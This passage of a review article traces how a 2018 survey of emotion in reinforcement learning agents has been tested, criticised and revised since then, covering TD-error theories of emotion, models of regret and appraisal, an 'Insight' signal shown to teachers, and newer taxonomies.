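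The questionnaire result is the more informative of the two. People might enjoy a robot with moving ears and music even if its expressions were random, but they could not reliably identify its appraisals unless the expressions conveyed information about them. Researchers later studied whether such signals help people teach a robot.

### Systems that fit several functions

The survey's text and overview table list different functions for emotion in some systems. The text contradicts itself on Goerke's robot, citing it both as an example of reward modification and as a robot whose emotions have no effect on learning or behaviour, while the table lists only reward modification. The survey also classes emotion in Bozinovski's agent as an epiphenomenon, meaning that it doesn't affect learning or behaviour, yet reports that the agent solved a maze with emotion as its primary reward.

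Other cases come from real overlap between the categories. The text places the agents of Ahn and Picard, Zhang and Liu, and Matsuda and colleagues under state modification, but the table places them under action selection. The table describes Ahn and Picard's agent as including an emotional value in the total value of each action. A designer could see this as a change to what the agent learns about or to how it chooses. The temperature is similarly hard to classify, because it is a setting of the algorithm and also affects which action the agent picks.

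In some systems, emotion has more than one function. The table lists only reward modification for Gadanho and Hallam's robot, but Gadanho (2003) describes their emotion system as responsible for "both reinforcement and behavior switching", because the robot had trouble learning when to change from one behaviour to another. The five functions are useful as a list of places where a designer can connect an emotion, but less useful as separate groups, and the number of systems in each is only approximate.

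### How far the results can be trusted

Most of the surveyed papers report a benefit. Of the 43 entries in the survey's table of results, 26 evaluate learning at least in part, and these typically report higher rewards, faster learning or fewer collisions. Some gains came with drawbacks; for example, the simulated robot of Lee-Johnson and colleagues had fewer collisions but took longer to travel. Only four entries evaluate how people responded to the system.

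The table gives the direction of each result but rarely its size, and Moerland and colleagues did not calculate an average effect across studies. Doing so would have been difficult because most teams built their own test, usually a small grid world. A team that designs both the emotion and the test world can easily end up with a world that suits the emotion. Researchers are also less likely to publish an emotional agent that failed, so the share of positive results probably overstates how often emotion helps.

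Moerland and colleagues criticize the field's methods. They found no emotional test scenario that other researchers had reproduced, and they often could not work out how a system had been implemented. Some researchers who used questionnaires reported only some of the questions, which makes it easier to mistake a chance result for a finding. The survey recommends that researchers support claims about learning by including a comparison with an agent without emotion, and check claims about realistic emotions against a psychological theory or, ideally, human data.

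### A larger experiment with controls

*A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Prasad, 2026) addresses several of these complaints. Prasad uses appraisals to produce behaviour that resembles seven psychological disorders, including anxiety, depression and addiction. Each disorder has one adjustable setting and a main measure chosen before the experiments were run. The study has 1,375 runs, with ten random seeds (independent repetitions of the training) for most conditions.

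The anxiety experiment is the most relevant to the survey. The agent could take a safe route to a small reward or a route past lava to a much larger one. Prasad subtracted a penalty from the reward when the agent's "coping potential" was low, which happened when threats were in view. As the penalty increased, the share of choices that went to the risky goal fell from 73 percent to 43, 20, 10 and finally 0.

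Four control agents had no such penalty: a standard agent, one that received random numbers in place of appraisals, one with a general curiosity bonus, and one that received the real appraisals as extra information. They chose the risky goal between 53 and 100 percent of the time, so they all avoided it far less than the anxious agent did.

Prasad then kept the penalty at full strength but changed the appraisal that triggered it, by shuffling the appraisals, replacing them with noise, or using a different appraisal. The avoidance almost disappeared, and agents took the risky route at least 80 percent of the time. This shows that not just any penalty of the same size would have made the agent avoid the lava. It does not show that the signal has to be an emotion. Coping potential is calculated here from the fraction of threats in view, so a penalty linked to a simple threat detector would do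 the same thing.

The experiment also shows how avoidance can last after its cause is gone. When Prasad removed the penalty and continued training, the agents chose the risky goal only 20 percent of the time on average, because an agent that stays away never learns that the route is now worth taking. Temporarily penalizing the safe route raised that figure to 93 percent. The same treatment would not help Maggie, because her worst memory of Alvaro remains however well he behaves.

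This work has much more repetition and much better controls than most of the work in the survey. Prasad also used some public test environments and reported failures, such as an early version of compulsive checking that reduced checking instead of causing it. But some of the reporting is inconsistent. Under the stated rule, only runs that solved the task at least half the time counted towards the symptom results, yet in one "mania" condition the agent died in every episode. For a 3D version of the experiment, the main text gives five seeds and the appendix gives three.

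Prasad leaves open the survey's main practical question, whether emotion helps an agent learn. Giving the agent appraisals without a penalty did not raise its success rate in any of four environments. In three of them, the standard agent already succeeded every time, so there was no room to improve. In the fourth, which had moving obstacles, the standard agent succeeded 30 percent of the time and the agent with appraisals succeeded 10 percent of the time. Only the anxiety and mania settings act through an appraisal, while the other five change the reward or discount factor directly. Prasad did not compare the agents with data from people or animals, or repeat any of the survey's emotional scenarios.

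### Advice for engineers

Moerland and colleagues advise engineers to decide first what the emotion is for and then choose its type and source to suit. If a delivery robot only needs to show people that it is stuck, its designer can choose frustration, derive it from a lack of progress and leave the learning algorithm unchanged. If the robot should have fewer collisions, the designer first has to decide whether the emotion will change the reward, the learning settings or the choice of action. Fear would then be a reasonable choice, and it could be derived from collisions or expected losses.

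Moerland, Broekens and Jonker also encourage researchers to combine several sources and functions of emotion in one system, and they single out the trained connections of Williams and colleagues as a promising method. But they repeat a warning by Lola Cañamero, an early researcher on emotion in robots, that an agent should have no more emotion than the complexity of its interaction with its environment requires.

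## How researchers have used and revised the survey since 2018

Crossref, a registry in which academic publishers record their articles and references, counted 131 citations of the survey as of May 2026, or about 15 a year since it appeared online. The count doesn't measure how many of the citing papers used the survey's classification, and several recent papers cite the survey only as background.

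*CosmoCore-Evo* (2025), a paper on training AI to write code, cites the survey for how "intrinsic motivations like valence" and arousal can influence exploration. This description mixes two parts of the survey's classification, which treats valence and arousal as dimensions of an emotion and intrinsic motivation as a possible source of one. In *Artificial Emotion* (2025), Li, Sun and colleagues cite the survey for a general remark that rewards shape an agent's behaviour much as emotional conditioning would, then set up their own categories.

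Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, come closer to using the survey's content. They cite it for the idea that designers can derive emotions from how an agent makes decisions, and that these emotions can steer its actions or communicate its internal state. But they don't place their own emotion signal in the survey's classification either.

### A single source for every emotion

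Broekens, who co-wrote the survey, proposed the most far-reaching revision five months after the journal issue. *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (Broekens, 2018) argues that all emotions are "manifestations of reward processing", and specifically of TD errors. In this theory, a positive error is joy and a negative one is distress. Hope and fear are errors that arise while an agent imagines a possible future, so they require a model of the world. Disappointment and relief are errors that correct an earlier hope or fear.

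Broekens illustrates disappointment with a lottery ticket on which every number matches except the last. A simpler example is a game in which a player wins 800 if three coin tosses all come up heads. The game is worth 100 before the first toss, 200 after one head and 400 after two, so the first two heads produce positive errors of 100 and 200. If the third toss is tails, the value drops to zero and the error is −400, even though the player has lost no money.

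The theory keeps the survey's four sources of emotion but lets only the TD error produce an emotion directly:

| Source in the survey | Role in Broekens's theory |
|---|---|
| Homeostasis | Hunger, pain and other bodily signals help determine the reward but are not emotions |
| Appraisal | Whether an event helps a goal corresponds to the TD error, while novelty alone is not enough for an emotion |
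| Value and reward | The TD error produces the emotion, while rewards and values only contribute to it |
| Hard-wired links | Reflexes such as startle are "proto-emotions" |

This excludes surprise, which is neither positive nor negative, and disgust at a foul taste, both on Ekman's list of basic emotions. It would also exclude some of the surveyed systems, because Broekens requires any signal called hope or fear to involve looking ahead. The robot Maggie's fear would fail this test because it comes from the worst value the robot remembers, not from simulating what might happen next. The theory also replaces the definition Jacobs and colleagues used, which treated hope and fear as the value of the current state. Under that definition, hope would persist once values settled at a stable level, but people stop hoping for things they have come to expect.

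Broekens's evidence consists mostly of parallels between emotions and TD errors. Both arise when a situation changes in a way that matters to the individual, affect later behaviour, and serve long-term well-being. People with half a million are distressed if they have just lost another half million, but delighted if they have just won their first. Broekens also cites a 1978 study in which lottery winners were no happier a year later. Brain areas involved in emotion, such as the amygdala and parts of the prefrontal cortex, also seem to help process rewards. In simulations by Broekens and a co-author, agents that calculated their errors too optimistically kept gambling and had weaker fear signals and stronger joy signals.

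The examples about money are evidence against treating joy as a fixed response to wealth. They don't favor the TD error over other explanations, though, because any theory in which people compare an outcome with a reference point would predict the same thing. The later experiments by Parr and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the TD error theory, because prediction errors explained only part of what people felt.

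Some of the agreement also comes from how Broekens defines emotion. His definition requires a positive or negative reaction to a change, and this reaction gives feedback for future behaviour. A TD error has these properties by construction. States that lack them, such as surprise and long-lasting moods, don't count as emotions.

Broekens acknowledges that the theory can't yet explain reactions to music and humour. He suggests that mood might correspond to the current value and emotions to changes in it. A depressed person would then react weakly to sad events because the situation can hardly get worse. Anger and guilt need an agent that can hold someone responsible, which standard RL does not provide. The theory is also difficult to test. Broekens considers human adults poor subjects because they regulate their feelings, imagine other things during an experiment and have settled habits. Children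 and animals would be better, but researchers would first need reliable ways to measure how intense their emotions are.

Broekens also applies the theory to animal welfare, proposing that a species is a candidate for having emotions if only TD learning can explain its behaviour. Broekens excludes machines that explicitly compute the TD error, because simulating an emotion does not create a feeling, just as simulating the weather does not create rain. The criterion must therefore depend on more than the TD error, probably on a living body, since Broekens holds that emotions are grounded in bodily sensations. Broekens cites the survey to show that researchers had no accepted framework connecting emotion and RL, but does not rely on it for this argument.

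### Regret and appraisal

Broekens and Dai (2019), in *A TDRL Model for the Emotion of Regret*, extended the theory to choices that turn out badly. They define regret about an action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ as

$$\text{Regret}(a_t) = \max_b Q_{\text{new}}(s_t,b) - Q_{\text{new}}(s_t,a_t)$$

where $Q_{\text{new}}$ is the value of an action after the agent has taken the bad outcome into account. If turning right is now worth 10 and turning left would have been worth 20, regret about turning right is 10. If turning right has merely fallen from 30 to 29, the TD error is negative but there is no regret, because right is still the better choice.

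They tested the definition in a maze with a reward of 20 at the end of the left arm and 30 at the end of the right. Once the agent had learned to turn right, they changed the larger reward to 29, 10 or −30, let the agent walk there once more, and updated its values in three ways. The change to 29 never produced regret. After the larger changes, Q-learning updates along the path produced regret only about the last step. Updates with SARSA, a related algorithm that uses the action the agent took next, spread regret over the whole path, including steps after which the agent could still have gone left. The third method simulated many complete runs for every alternative action along the path, and only this method centred the regret on the fork where the agent had turned right.

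Broekens and Dai count this as evidence for the TD theory. But the method that worked calculates its new values by averaging the total reward of simulated runs, not from TD errors, so the result supports the importance of imagined alternatives at least as much as it supports the TD theory.

In 2024, Zhang, Hilpert, Broekens and Jokinen returned to appraisal theory in *Simulating Emotions with an Integrated Computational Model of Appraisal and Reinforcement Learning*. Their model predicts emotions by evaluating how sudden an event is, whether it is relevant to a goal, whether it helps or hinders that goal, and how much power the agent has over the situation. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* that the predicted emotion in such a model does not influence the agent's choices or learning, and that designers still specify the task's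 transitions and rewards by hand. In the survey's terms, appraisal is the source and the emotion is an epiphenomenon. The emotion's lack of influence matters little if the aim is to predict what a person feels rather than to improve an agent.

### Showing a teacher what a robot is learning

Moerland and colleagues hoped that emotion signals could show users what state a robot is in. Broekens described how this might work in teaching. The robot expresses an emotion that fits the state of its learning, and its owner reacts. The robot then ignores reactions that have nothing to do with the task, such as a frown at a difficult email, and treats the rest as feedback. Broekens and a co-author later developed the idea, arguing that RL is a powerful way to learn tasks but not transparent to the average user.

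Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens designed a signal for one particular misunderstanding. They examined 816 statements by people who had watched RL agents and described how they thought the agents learned. Observers often mistook exploration for random behaviour, or decided that an agent was learning nothing because it kept failing. The signal, called Insight, is meant to resemble an "Aha!" moment. It is a moving average of the size of recent TD errors:

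$$\text{Insight}_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\delta_{t-i}|$$

The researchers used a window of $N = 5$ steps, so an isolated error of 1 or −1 produces an Insight of 0.2 for five steps, which is easier to notice than a brief flash. They ignored the sign of the error because the agent can learn as much from a disappointment as from a pleasant surprise.

They tested the signal on a simulated cleaning robot in an 8 by 8 grid. The robot received a reward of 0.5 for cleaning each of two dirt patches, 1 for reaching the exit and −1 for breaking a vase. Each run lasted 300 episodes, and they averaged the results over five random seeds. High peaks of Insight appeared in roughly the first 2,400 steps, before the robot's rewards visibly improved. The robot kept learning after its behaviour had settled, and Insight continued in weakening waves while its estimates for earlier steps adjusted to the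 rewards that followed.

Vases produced by far the highest average Insight, a pattern the researchers compare to trauma, though not literally. This happens because a robot that avoids vases hits them too rarely for the error to fade, whereas the error at the exit falls below 1 percent of its original size after 50 visits at the learning rate of 0.1 used here. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens suggest that a teacher could trace a robot's avoidance of an empty corner to a past spike in error. The teacher would need to have seen or recorded the spike when it happened, because a robot that stays away from the corner produces no new error there.

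A robot can also show high Insight without learning, because the formula averages its errors rather than the changes it makes in response to them. A robot with a learning rate of zero would repeat the same errors forever and still show high Insight, even though this is a failure a teacher would want to detect. Random outcomes would also keep producing errors, and therefore an Insight signal, after learning had ended.

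Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens have not yet tested Insight with human teachers, so nobody knows whether it would correct teachers' misunderstanding or improve their teaching. They warn that people might trust an expressive robot too much, and that designers could use such signals to manipulate teachers into giving more feedback. Insight fits the survey's category of epiphenomenon only until a teacher acts on the signal, because it would then influence the robot's learning through the teacher.

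### A rival account based on goals

Broekens also co-authored a competing account, *A Computational Implementation of a Goal-Directed Theory of Affect* (Hilpert, Szűcs and colleagues, 2026), which turns a theory by the psychologist Agnes Moors, another co-author, into a working model. The paper describes models based on RL and similar methods as "theoretically underspecified" because researchers often label error signals as emotions without enough support from psychology, and it cites Broekens's 2018 theory as one example.

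In their model, affect (how good or bad the agent's state is) has two parts. For a single goal,

$$A = A_D + A_R, \qquad A_D = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } D = 0 \\ -vD & \text{if } D > 0 \end{cases}, \qquad A_R = v\,p$$

Here $v$ is the importance of the goal, $D$ is the distance from it, and $p$ is the chance that the best available action will achieve it. In one simulation, the agent's goal is to throw a six, with an importance of 1 and a starting distance of 5. Its affect is −5 before it can throw and about −4.83 when it can, because it then has a one-in-six chance of success. Throwing a six raises its affect to 1. In the version that counts near misses, a five raises it to −1 and a one leaves it at −5.

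The two theories give different results for situations that don't change. If a robot has waited an hour for a charger and correctly expects to keep waiting, its TD error is zero, so Broekens's 2018 theory gives no distress. In the goal-directed model, affect stays negative because the goal is still far away. This difference may be partly about words, since Broekens excludes lasting states from emotion, while the newer model also covers moods. The goal-directed model's distance term closely resembles the survey's well-being formula, in which a robot's score falls as its needs move away from their set points.

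The model is at an early stage. Its agents do not learn, and Hilpert, Szűcs and colleagues have not compared the results with human data. Moors's theory doesn't include exact formulas, so the researchers chose simple ones. As a result, the distance to the goal can contribute 5 points or more and the chance of success at most 1, so the distance dominates.

Liu and colleagues apply the same psychological theory to agents that do learn. One network learns how much weight to give energy, safety and achievement in each state, while a pretrained controller chooses the actions. This network learns from a single high-level goal, such as long-term survival, so nobody has to write a rule that low energy makes food more important. It performed better than fixed weights and hand-written rules in test worlds that the researchers had built themselves. The survey found only two systems whose designers had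 not defined the emotions in advance, and this work continues in that direction.

### Newer classifications

In 2026, Barthet, Khalifa, Liapis and Yannakakis published *Affective Reinforcement Learning: A Taxonomy and Survey*. As Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens summarize it, affect can shape an agent's rewards, drive its choice of action or form part of its state. These uses match reward modification, action selection and state modification, three of the five functions in the 2018 survey.

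Earlier work by the same four researchers is harder to fit into the survey's categories. In *Play with Emotion*, Barthet, Khalifa and colleagues (2022) trained agents in a racing game to reproduce both the behaviour and the arousal of human players. They also used arousal to influence which strategies the agents explored, which resembles the survey's category of action selection. But the agents learned to match an emotional pattern recorded from people, and the survey has no category for emotion as a learning target.

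Li and colleagues cover a wider range of AI, including large language models. They list 12 functions of artificial emotion and rate how far researchers have developed each one. Some have close counterparts in the survey:

| Category in the 2018 survey | Closest function in Li and colleagues | Their rating |
|---|---|---|
| Value and reward | Affect based on what is at stake in a task | Early |
| Appraisal, action selection | Control of attention and strategy | Early |
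| Homeostasis | Homeostatic drives | Absent |
| Epiphenomenon | Social expression of emotion | Partial |
| None | Memory that favours emotional events | Partial |
| Outside the survey's scope | Learning from human preferences | Partial |

The last two rows reflect changes in AI since 2018. Developers now routinely train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which Li and colleagues treat as a form of emotional feedback. Moerland and colleagues had excluded human emotion as a teaching signal. Memory has become a separate category because many newer systems store information and retrieve it later. When one memory network grouped its entries partly by emotion, its accuracy rose from 46.1 to 51.1 percent on one dataset and from 80 to 89.3 percent on another.

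The "absent" rating for homeostatic drives is hard to defend. Li and colleagues use it for functions that nobody has implemented, but the survey they cite has seven entries in which emotion comes mainly from homeostasis. They also describe iCub robots that become more cautious as their batteries run down. They may have had a more demanding kind of self-preservation in mind. Researchers also still disagree about where bodily needs belong. Li and colleagues group homeostatic drives with intrinsic motivation, whereas Moerland and colleagues paired homeostasis with extrinsic motivation.

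Li and colleagues also say that standard evaluation methods are absent, seven years after Moerland, Broekens and Jonker complained that researchers did not reproduce each other's tests. Li and colleagues call for ethical research into whether AI could one day suffer, but they don't draw on the survey there.

In *Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence*, Zall, Kheyrkhah and colleagues (2026) organise the field around interaction with people. Their main categories are recognising a user's emotion, reasoning about emotion within the agent, and expressing emotion through text, speech or a face. They narrowed 2,500 records to 298 studies. Only a quarter of those studies fall mainly under the agent's own emotional processing, the category closest to the subject of the 2018 survey. They compare their survey with five other recent ones, of which only the one by Li and colleagues covers how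 emotions arise in an agent.
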